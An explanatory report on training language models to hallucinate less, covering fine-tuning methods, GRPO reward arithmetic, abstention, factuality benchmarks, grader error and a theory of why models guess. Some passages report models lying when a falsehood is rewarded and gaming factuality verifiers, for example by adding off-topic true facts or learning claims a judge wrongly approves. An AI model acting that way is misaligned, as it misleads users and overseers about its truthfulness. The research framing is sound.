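# Reducing hallucination in language models through training: the methods, the measurements and the costs

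## What hallucination is and what training after pretraining changes

Large language models write false statements as fluently as true ones. A hallucination is a plausible false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Fact-checking can catch some hallucinations after a model produces them. Developers also try to prevent them by further training a model that has already learned to produce language, so that it gives fewer wrong answers and declines more of the questions it cannot answer.

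In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-source model of the time, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. Each date would have looked plausible on its own, because it had the right form and came without a hedge. A reader could detect the guess only by comparing attempts or checking Kalai's real birthday. Newer models did no better on a different question in November 2025, when GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek's chatbot each invented a different meaning for the letters PGGB, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

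### Contradicting a text, inventing a fact

The birthday answers are wrong about the world, but a model can also contradict a text that the user has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original article reported that the agency approved it in 2019. Researchers call a contradiction of the user's input an intrinsic hallucination, and they call fabrications like the birthday answers extrinsic. The difference matters for training because the evidence against an intrinsic hallucination is already in the prompt, while somebody has to find the evidence against an extrinsic one.

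In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter definition, in which an extrinsic hallucination is output that conflicts with the model's training data rather than with the world. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, it may answer "Tokyo". That answer has been false since the Paris games of 2024, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues count it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a user supplies a document that puts the 2024 games on Mars and asks what the document says, "Paris" is a hallucination because it conflicts with the document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction between hallucination and factuality.

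The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Most training experiments use a simpler method and mark answers against an answer key or web pages, so an out-of-date answer usually counts as a hallucination in their results.

### Lies and slips

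Hallucination is different from lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made to get the listener to accept it. A model's "belief" here is only the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. Ren and colleagues put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, then ask it neutral questions about the same fact and compare the answers. The birthday answers would not qualify as lies, because a model that gives three dates in three attempts has no consistent answer to contradict. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, but the result suggests that better knowledge alone does little to prevent lying.

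Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found a similar separation between lying and ordinary error inside a single model. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to lie, then switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Lying fell to roughly the model's usual error rate, but the ordinary errors remained. The evidence is narrow because the model was lying on command, about facts it rarely got wrong.

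The line between hallucination and ordinary reasoning error is less clear. Kalai and colleagues also asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. There is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The question contains everything needed to answer it, but the model processes text in chunks of several letters, called tokens, which makes counting letters difficult. By contrast, no amount of careful reasoning will produce a birthday that is absent from the training data. The 2025 paper still classes the miscount as an intrinsic hallucination, so the line is not settled. In practice, the two errors need different remedies, since better reasoning fixes the miscount but a model asked for the unknown birthday should say "I don't know". Benchmarks rarely separate the two. For instance, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) counts every wrong choice on GPQA, a set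 of multiple-choice science questions, as a hallucination, though some of those choices may well come from bad reasoning.

### The stages of training

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Pretraining sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. That writing isn't labeled true or false, as OpenAI points out in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), and a model trained on it will produce some false statements for statistical reasons even if every sentence in the data is true. All further training is fine-tuning, which takes three main forms.

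In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to raise the probability of each answer given its prompt. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(y|x), where x is the prompt and y the answer to imitate. The formula has no term for whether the model had any basis for y. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this way to give the correct answers to factual questions. On CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and without documents to consult, its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 71.1% of all questions while its correct answers fell from 40.1% to 28.9%. The wrong and correct answers after fine-tuning add up to 100%, so the model no longer declined any questions.

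In preference training, a person or a program marks one of two answers to a prompt as better, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer and less likely to give the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs directly, without a separate model that scores answers. To reduce hallucination, the answer marked as better has to be the truer one, rather than the more polite or more complete one.

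In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, a scoring program gives the answer a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program may compare the answer with a key, or it may be a verifier, which checks the answer against evidence and is often another language model. Chen and colleagues stress that supervised fine-tuning and DPO usually learn from answers collected beforehand, whereas online reinforcement learning scores fresh answers from the current model, including mistakes it has only just begun to make.

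Every method of training after pretraining changes the probabilities of a model's possible answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 60% of the time and with "I don't know" 10% of the time. Fine-tuning can reduce the 60% by making either the correct answer or "I don't know" more likely, but training the model to say "I don't know" more often can easily reduce the 30% too.

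### Reward, and a price for moving

A model that training pushes towards reward alone may drift far from its starting point and lose skills that the reward does not measure. Developers therefore often charge for the movement. Chen and colleagues give the usual objective, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is an answer that the model samples for it. The model in training is π, and π(·|x) is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible answers to x. The reward is r(x, y), and E is the average over prompts and sampled answers. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are by averaging log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the answers that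 π produces. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly divergence is penalized. At β = 0 only the reward counts, while a very large β keeps the model almost unchanged from π_ref.

As a toy case of how the penalty behaves, suppose a question has two possible replies, a guess and "I don't know". If the reference model abstains half the time and training raises that to 90%, the divergence is 0.37 (in natural logarithms). If the reference model abstains only 1% of the time and training raises that to 50%, the divergence is 1.61. The penalty is largest when training favors replies that the reference model almost never gave, so a model that rarely abstains is penalized more for learning to do so. The penalty can still be small. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, and to 0.003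 for the 4-billion one, with rewards of 0 or 1. At 0.001, the larger change in the toy case would reduce the reward by 0.0016, although real answers have many tokens and the divergence adds up across them.

The objective leaves open how to turn rewards into adjustments. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The group-relative advantage of answer i is:

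A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. Wei and colleagues use a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model responds to the birthday question four times, with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. The mean reward is then −0.25 and the standard deviation, dividing by four, is 0.83.

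| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct date | 1 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| A wrong date | −1 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| Another wrong date | −1 | −0.75 | −0.90 |

(Dividing by three instead, as some software does for a standard deviation, shrinks the advantages to 1.31, 0.26 and −0.78 and leaves their order alone.)

The abstention gains probability even though its reward is zero, because zero is above the group's average. Replacing one of the wrong dates with the correct one raises the mean to 0.25, which gives the same abstention an advantage of −0.30, so it loses probability. With this reward, GRPO encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group and discourages it in the opposite case, without anyone having to label the questions beforehand. If all four answers are wrong, they all get the same reward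 and the model learns nothing from the group, so training can favour abstention only if at least one of the samples abstains.

### Abstention and the knowledge boundary

An abstention is a response that declines to answer because the model does not know. A model that always abstains never hallucinates but is useless, so the aim is for it to abstain only when it does not know the answer. Researchers use the term "knowledge boundary" for the line between questions that a model can answer reliably using what it learned and those that it cannot. Some questions are clearly outside every model's boundary, such as those Bang and colleagues ask about things that do not exist, like a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. For questions about real facts, the boundary differs between models, so researchers have to test each model to find it.

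Wei and colleagues sample 256 answers to each training question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and mark the question as out of knowledge if none is correct. For one of their comparison methods, they then replace the right answer to each of these questions with "I don't know" and fine-tune the model on the resulting data.

Counting a question as known if at least one of 256 sampled answers is correct is a generous test of knowledge. A model that gets a question right only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of passing. Even guessing uniformly among 365 dates would pass a birthday question about half the time, though real guesses cluster on likelier dates, so the true figure would differ. A stricter test could require a minimum share of correct samples, but it would treat more half-learned facts as unknown.

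Either version needs an answer key, which exists for a training set but not for a question a user has just typed. Without a key, one can still check whether a model's answers agree with each other. Kalai and colleagues (2026) have a model answer twice, ask the same model whether the two answers are consistent, and substitute an abstention if they are not. This check would catch DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays but miss a false date that a model repeated every time.

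Four approaches to reducing hallucination build on these training methods. Developers can penalise errors so that a wrong answer scores below an abstention. They can use preference pairs to make the model prefer truer answers. They can reward verified content, using a verifier to check answers against evidence during reinforcement learning. They can also limit the update, through the KL penalty or the choice of training data. Retrieval gives a model documents to read before it answers, and decoding methods change how it picks tokens from its probabilities. Neither changes the trained model, so this report covers them only where they affect the training evidence. Retrieval does so fairly often. For example, Wei and colleagues test their models with and without documents, and Chen and colleagues use retrieved web pages to compute the reward.

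## How hallucination is counted

Hallucination is easiest to count on short questions that have one right answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known set of such questions, SimpleQA. It contains 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). OpenAI kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer and at least one of four responses from its own models was wrong. Because the questions were chosen to be hard, error rates on SimpleQA do not estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use.

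A second language model grades each response against the answer key. A response is correct if it contains the key's answer and contradicts nothing in it. It is wrong if it contradicts the key in any way, and "not attempted" if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A response is graded wrong if it names him but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored. Expressing doubt doesn't change the grade unless the model withholds the answer altogether.

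### One set of answers, several rates

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 40 right and 55 wrong, and abstains on 5. Model B gets 35 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 50.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers over all questions) | 40% | 35% |
| Coverage (attempts over all questions) | 95% | 50% |
| Wrong answers over all questions | 55% | 15% |
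| Wrong answers over attempted questions | 58% | 30% |
| Wrong answers over questions not answered correctly | 92% | 23% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | −15 | +20 |

A ranks higher on accuracy because that measure gives an abstention and a wrong answer the same zero, but B ranks higher on all three hallucination rates and the net score. Which model is better to use depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses p points, A scores 40 − 55p and B scores 35 − 15p, so A scores higher only when p is below 1/8.

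If B were a retrained version of A, its developer could truthfully report that the hallucination rate fell by 73%, 48% or 75%, depending on the denominator. Wrong answers over all questions measure how many false answers users receive, but a model can bring that rate to zero by never answering. Wrong answers over attempts measure how far to trust an answer the model gives, but two models' rates cover different sets of questions because the models abstain on different ones. Wrong answers over wrong answers plus abstentions measure how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it fails to give the right answer. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of released models, reports hallucination this way. This rate can rise when a model improves. If B learned enough to turn 30 of its 50 abstentions into right answers, it would still make 15 errors, but the rate would rise from 23% to 43%.

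Real models show the same spread. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong, while its gpt-5-thinking-mini, also from 2025, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini was about two thirds lower as a share of all questions, but less than a third lower as a share of attempted questions (54% compared with 76%).

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Both models were wrong on 46% of the questions they attempted, but GPT-5 attempted 95% of the questions and Opus 4 only 36%. Over all questions, GPT-5 was right on 51% and wrong on 44%, while Opus 4 was right on 19% and wrong on 16%, and none of these rates is enough on its own to work out the others.

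SimpleQA's summary metric is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are correct. With C correct answers, N questions and T attempts, the F-score is 2C / (N + T), which gives A 41% and B 47%. The F-score can reverse a ranking by accuracy. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) found that, in a test of recall from memory, OpenAI's o3 had higher accuracy than GPT-5 (57.0% to 55.7%) but a lower F-score (57.6 to 59.7), because GPT-5 abstained more.

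The F-score still rewards a fair amount of guessing. On average, one more attempt raises it whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. For B, that threshold is 23%. If B guessed on ten of the questions it skipped and got three right, its F-score would rise from 46.7% to 47.5%, even though the seven new errors would cut its net score from +20 to +16. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead, which some researchers also state in the prompt. With a penalty of 9 points, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right, and all eight models they tested in 2024 fell well short of that.

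### What counts as an attempt

The rates also depend on how the grader classifies answers that don't fit neatly into a category. Haas and colleagues rebuilt SimpleQA partly because its questions are repetitive (119 ask when a Colombian municipality was founded) and partly because some of its answer keys are wrong. They cut it to 1,000 questions, then looked for responses that are hard to grade by grading each one ten times and reading those whose grades varied most.

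Many of the hard cases were numbers. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the original answer key gave 8,282, and the original grader marked 8,333 as wrong. The new key gives an acceptable range. Other hard cases were responses that listed several guesses without settling on one. These now count as not attempted, so a model gets no credit for naming every plausible answer. The grader also had trouble with soft refusals, such as a reply that a television series never states the number the user wants.

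There is no common standard for grading answers. Under the prompt that Haas and colleagues use, a model asked to name Barack Obama's children is wrong if it replies only "Malia", but has not attempted the question if it gives Malia and admits to being unsure about the other. The SimpleQA grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) lists incomplete answers as incorrect without making that distinction. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses a similar prompt with a fourth grade for partial answers. A difference of a few points between two papers may come only from the wording of the grading prompt.

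Search makes a much larger difference. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools, and they recommend the benchmark only for testing what a model recalls from memory. If a developer trains a model and also gives it a search engine, most of the drop in errors may come from the search engine.

### Long answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single grade for the whole response is too coarse. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each response into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checked them against Wikipedia. For a response y, the score is

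f(y) = (atomic facts in y that Wikipedia supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. This share is the response's factual precision, and researchers commonly report one minus it as the hallucination rate. Human checkers gave the ChatGPT of 2023 a FActScore of 58% on biographies. ChatGPT declined 14% of the prompts, which drop out of the average.

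A paper may use "hallucination rate" for two different measures. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, before their training, had a hallucination rate of 61.9% on long answers and 60.6% on short ones. These figures are close only by coincidence. The first is the share of extracted claims that are incorrect, and the second is the share of questions that the model answers wrongly.

FActScore treats every statement as checkable. That suits biographies but not sentences like "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", an example from *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024). The paper's alternative metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe an event or a state of the world with any necessary details of time and place. It searches Google for each claim, and a language model then judges whether up to ten search results support it.

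Any claim that the search results don't support counts as unsupported, even if nothing contradicts it. When human annotators checked 320 claims this way, 55% were supported, 42% were inconclusive and 2.8% were contradicted. So the evidence refuted about one in sixteen of the unsupported claims. More of them may well be false, but some were too vague to check, such as one that mentioned a systematic review without identifying it. A model could improve its VeriScore by making claims that a search engine easily confirms, without becoming more truthful.

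Factual precision also has a more basic weakness, which is that a model can raise it by saying less. VeriScore therefore adds a measure of recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here is how three invented replies to the same prompt would do with K = 30:

| Reply | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@K |
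|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1 | 1 | 100% | 6% |
| A short answer | 10 | 9 | 90% | 45% |
| A full answer | 50 | 40 | 80% | 89% |

Precision ranks the safe sentence first and F1@K ranks it last. But F1@K also ranks the full answer, with ten unsupported claims, far above the short answer with one, an ordering that might suit a student but not a doctor.

The score also depends on K. With K = 20, the short answer would score 60% instead of 45%. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they compare, whereas *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Under either method, adding a model that gives long answers can lower the other models' scores by raising K, so F1@K figures from different papers are rarely comparable. Min and colleagues recommend a simpler method, reporting the abstention rate and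 the average number of facts alongside precision. In their data, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT gave 37.

Precision and recall don't measure whether a response is about the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. In early experiments, they used factuality scores as a training reward, and the model, when asked who Leon Wildes is, said he is an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. They now also have a language model judge whether each answer is better overall than one from the model before this training.

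A more direct remedy is to write down what a good answer must contain. Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts for each question about an image, and a response counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (65% of responses against 59%) but covered the essential facts less often (60% against 68%). Their accuracy was close, at 44% and 47%. This method measures recall much better than a claim count does, but someone has to write a list for each of about 1,500 questions.

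### Faithfulness to a supplied document

A grader needs only the source text to check a summary. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) sorts the automatic metrics into three families. Similarity metrics measure how closely the summary matches a reference summary or the source, in wording or in meaning. Question-answering metrics turn key phrases of the summary into questions, answer them from the source and check whether the answers match the summary. Entailment metrics use a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. According to the paper, even the best of these metrics miss subtle errors and sometimes give accurate summaries low scores.

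The decoding method can change a model's score even when its training stays the same. BART, an older summarisation model, scored 61.9 on an entailment metric called AlignScore when it summarised news articles with beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and returns the most probable. With random sampling, the same model scored 19.2. A developer who compares a model before and after training, but also changes the decoding method, could easily mistake one effect for the other.

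Language models can also judge faithfulness directly. For the part of FACTS that tests faithfulness, people wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and two judge models assess whether every claim in a response is grounded in its document. A single ungrounded claim makes the whole response count as inaccurate. If each claim had an independent 98% chance of being grounded, a response with ten claims would pass 82% of the time and one with fifty claims 36% of the time.

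That strengthens the incentive for models to say little, so Cheng and colleagues disqualify responses that avoid the request. For example, if a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy described in a report, a reply that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges is disqualified, even though it is faithful to the report.

### How often the graders are wrong

Grading a short answer against a key is fairly reliable. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two. In a second check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. The grader failed 56 of the answers, but 15 of those were right. These errors were only 1.5% of all the grades but over a quarter of the apparent mistakes, because nearly all the answers were correct. Such errors matter more as models improve.

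Judging long responses against a document is much harder. Cheng and colleagues tested their judges on 320 responses that people had labelled. The precision and recall they publish imply the following counts, to which the last row adds an imaginary judge that approves everything:

| Judge | Grounded responses wrongly flagged | Ungrounded responses missed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
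| GPT-5 | 69 of 252 | 22 of 68 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 of 252 | 35 of 68 | 76% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 252 | 68 of 68 | 79% |

Both judges agreed with human raters less often than a judge that approves every response would have. Cheng and colleagues chose them on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting grounded and ungrounded responses, which is reasonable because a judge that approves everything is useless. But human raters accepted over half of the responses that each judge flagged. The judges for image questions did better. People confirmed 63% of the contradictions that the judge flagged, and the judge found 78% of those that people had marked.

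An automatic grader's false alarms and misses partly cancel in an average. People found 21% of the 320 responses ungrounded and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 23%, although it misjudged a quarter of the individual responses. The error rate of under 2% that Min and colleagues claim for their automatic FActScore also compares a model's average score with the human average, so it does not measure accuracy on single claims.

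Even when a grader's errors cancel out in the overall rate, they can hide a real improvement in a comparison. GPT-5 flagged 36% of the responses. If training halved the true rate of ungrounded responses and GPT-5 kept making mistakes at the same rates, the share it flagged would fall only to 32%.

Human labels are imperfect too. In a study by Song and colleagues, three annotators judged the same 50 claims against search results, and all three agreed on 82% of them. Some apparent grader error is probably real ambiguity about whether the evidence supports a claim.

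### When one verifier sets both the reward and the score

A verifier's mistakes do more damage when developers also train on its judgments, because a false claim that passes gets the same reward as a true one. If the same verifier then scores the finished model, it passes the same false claims again, and the reported improvement is larger than the real one.

As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 245 of the 320 responses, but people considered 35 of those 245 ungrounded. If training taught a model to write only the kinds of response that this judge approves, in the same proportions, the hallucination rate measured by the judge would be zero, but people would still find hallucination in about 14% of responses. The true figure could be higher, since reinforcement learning may train the model to make the kinds of false claim that the judge is especially likely to approve.

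Using a different verifier for the test reduces this problem, and the training studies do so to different degrees. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a fast version of VeriScore, built on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for the reward and the original version for the final score. They call this partial evidence that their model has not simply overfitted to one judge. The evidence is only partial because both versions extract claims and check them against Google results in the same way, so a weakness in that procedure would affect both.

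Chen, Asai and colleagues further separate the check used in training from the one used in testing. During training, Qwen3-32B compares the whole response with stored web pages and looks for contradictions. In the test on long answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 splits the response into claims and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini checks each one. Ye and colleagues train on one pair of summary metrics and test on others, with ChatGPT as an additional judge. However, one of the training metrics and one of the test metrics are both based on entailment.

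Even a fully independent verifier may be less accurate on the trained model's text than on the original model's. One version of automatic FActScore came within 0.4 points of the human average for ChatGPT but was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI, which writes its answers from search results. A change in writing style alone might therefore shift the score. The surest check is to have people label a sample of responses from before and after training, without knowing which is which.

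### What a claimed reduction has to state

Anyone claiming that training reduced hallucination should report at least the denominator, the coverage, the length of the answers, the grader, and whether search was on. Length hardly matters for short questions. If B is the retrained version of A, an adequate claim would be that wrong answers fell from 55% to 15% of all questions, while coverage fell from 95% to 50% and accuracy from 40% to 35%, with a named model and prompt as the grader and search off throughout.

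For long answers, the most useful measure of length is the number of supported claims per response, because a word count also rises when a model adds false claims. Developers should report the grader's error rate against human labels and how, if at all, the grader was used in training. If hallucinations fell by 73% but the model now skips half the questions, the developer should report both.

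## The case for penalising wrong answers more than abstentions

If an exam gives zero for both blank and wrong answers, a student who doesn't know the answer should guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep hallucinating for much the same reason. Pretraining produces a model that makes some false statements, even if its training data contain none. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalise wrong answers more than abstentions. Other researchers have built the same penalty into the training reward.

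### Why pretraining leads to false statements

Producing valid statements is in a sense harder than recognising them, because a model that generates only valid text has implicitly told the valid candidates from the invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by using a language model as a classifier. Call the set of valid texts V and the set of plausible but false ones E. Half of the classifier's test consists of texts from the distribution that the training data come from, which the theorem assumes to be entirely valid. The other half consists of errors picked at random from E. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of the test that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the rate at which the language model generates errors satisfies

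err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ is the difference between the probability that a text from the language model is one the classifier accepts and the same probability for a text from the training distribution.

The proof bounds the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors it accepts cannot exceed the probability that the model generates one of those accepted errors. The valid texts it rejects have a total probability in the training distribution that is within δ of the total the model gives to all rejected texts. The model's total includes rejected errors and rejected valid texts, and the valid ones have at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| altogether. Adding the two bounds counts every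 error the model can generate, whether accepted or rejected. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half the test.

A missing birthday illustrates the bound. Suppose that people who write about birthdays always give a date, but the training data leave one person out. When asked for that birthday, the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Two replies are valid (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 are errors. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every reply, including the true date, and gets half the test wrong. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

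A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. Such a model puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the training distribution, so δ equals 1 and the bound is negative. The theorem therefore rules out only a model that both avoids errors and closely matches its training text.

Pretraining pushes models towards that match. It minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts x, where p̂(x) is the model's probability for x. If the model gave too little total probability to the texts above the cut-off, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss, and any reasonably flexible model would learn to do this. The size of δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to this factor, so δ approaches zero as training settles. Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a measure of miscalibration, but it is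 unrelated to the confidence a model states in words. Their evidence that base models are calibrated comes partly from OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A model may no longer be well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are the worst case because they follow no pattern. Nobody can work out one person's from another's, so a model has to have seen each one. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate to the "singleton rate" sr, the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

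err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, again 364 for a birthday. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

The singletons matter because they indicate how much the data leave out. This is not a claim that models forget whatever they saw only once. Alan Turing showed that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next draw will be something new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data are singletons, then roughly a fifth of future birthday questions will concern people the data never covered, and a model that matches its training text will almost always answer those with a wrong date.

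The correction terms matter more for smaller datasets. If 20% of the training examples are singletons, the guaranteed minimum error rate, before subtracting δ, is 7.7% with a million examples and 18.0% with 100 million. There is an algorithm whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% in the larger case, so for big datasets the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

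The theorem assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors when these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that answers are random and unrelated to one another. When that assumption fails, models can make fewer errors, because they can guess many real facts from context, such as a person's nationality from a surname. The result therefore fits birthdays and dissertation titles better than it fits most knowledge. It also counts a long answer with a single false claim as an error, the same as one that is entirely false.

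Errors also arise when a model is too weak to represent a pattern, and the same bound applies to them. Trigram models, for example, chose each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two cases are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. A better model fixes this kind of error, but it still cannot supply a birthday that is missing from the data.

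### Why models go on guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive fine-tuning, even though developers could train models to abstain, because of how benchmarks score answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, abstaining is never the best choice, because even a wild guess has some chance of being right. They checked ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the software-engineering test SWE-bench. Nine grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

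Kalai and colleagues doubt that existing hallucination benchmarks will correct the incentive to guess, since a model that abstains when unsure will gain on a few specialised tests and lose on nearly all the prominent ones. They want the prominent tests to deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did and several Indian entrance exams have done.

The right penalty depends on how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs L and an abstention earns 0. A model with probability t of being right expects t − (1 − t)L from answering. This is positive only if

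t > L / (1 + L)

With L = 3 the threshold is 75%. A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should abstain. At 80% sure it would expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and should answer. Turned round, the formula gives the penalty for any desired threshold, L = t/(1 − t), which is 1 for 50% and 9 for 90%. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

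### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Penalties for wrong answers are not new in hallucination research. What Kalai and colleagues add is that the question itself should state the rule, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and explaining how many points a mistake costs. Without that information, no single way of behaving is best. Take a model that faces four questions and has a 95%, 80%, 60% and 30% chance of getting them right. Its expected total score depends on how many it attempts:

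| Questions attempted | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2.65 | 1.30 | −9.50 |
| The three likeliest | 2.35 | 1.70 | −3.50 |
| Only the likeliest | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Each row has the best score in one column. A model that is given the penalty can pick the best row every time, but one that has to guess the penalty will do badly on some tests, however well it estimates when its answers are likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for the ability to adjust to the penalty in this way. An evaluator can test for it by raising the threshold and checking whether the error rate falls accordingly, without asking the model to state any probabilities.

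The 2026 follow-up paper, "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations", applies the argument to SimpleQA. Its code asks four frontier models all the SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining, and grades the replies with SimpleQA's own prompt. The paper also uses the consistency check mentioned earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

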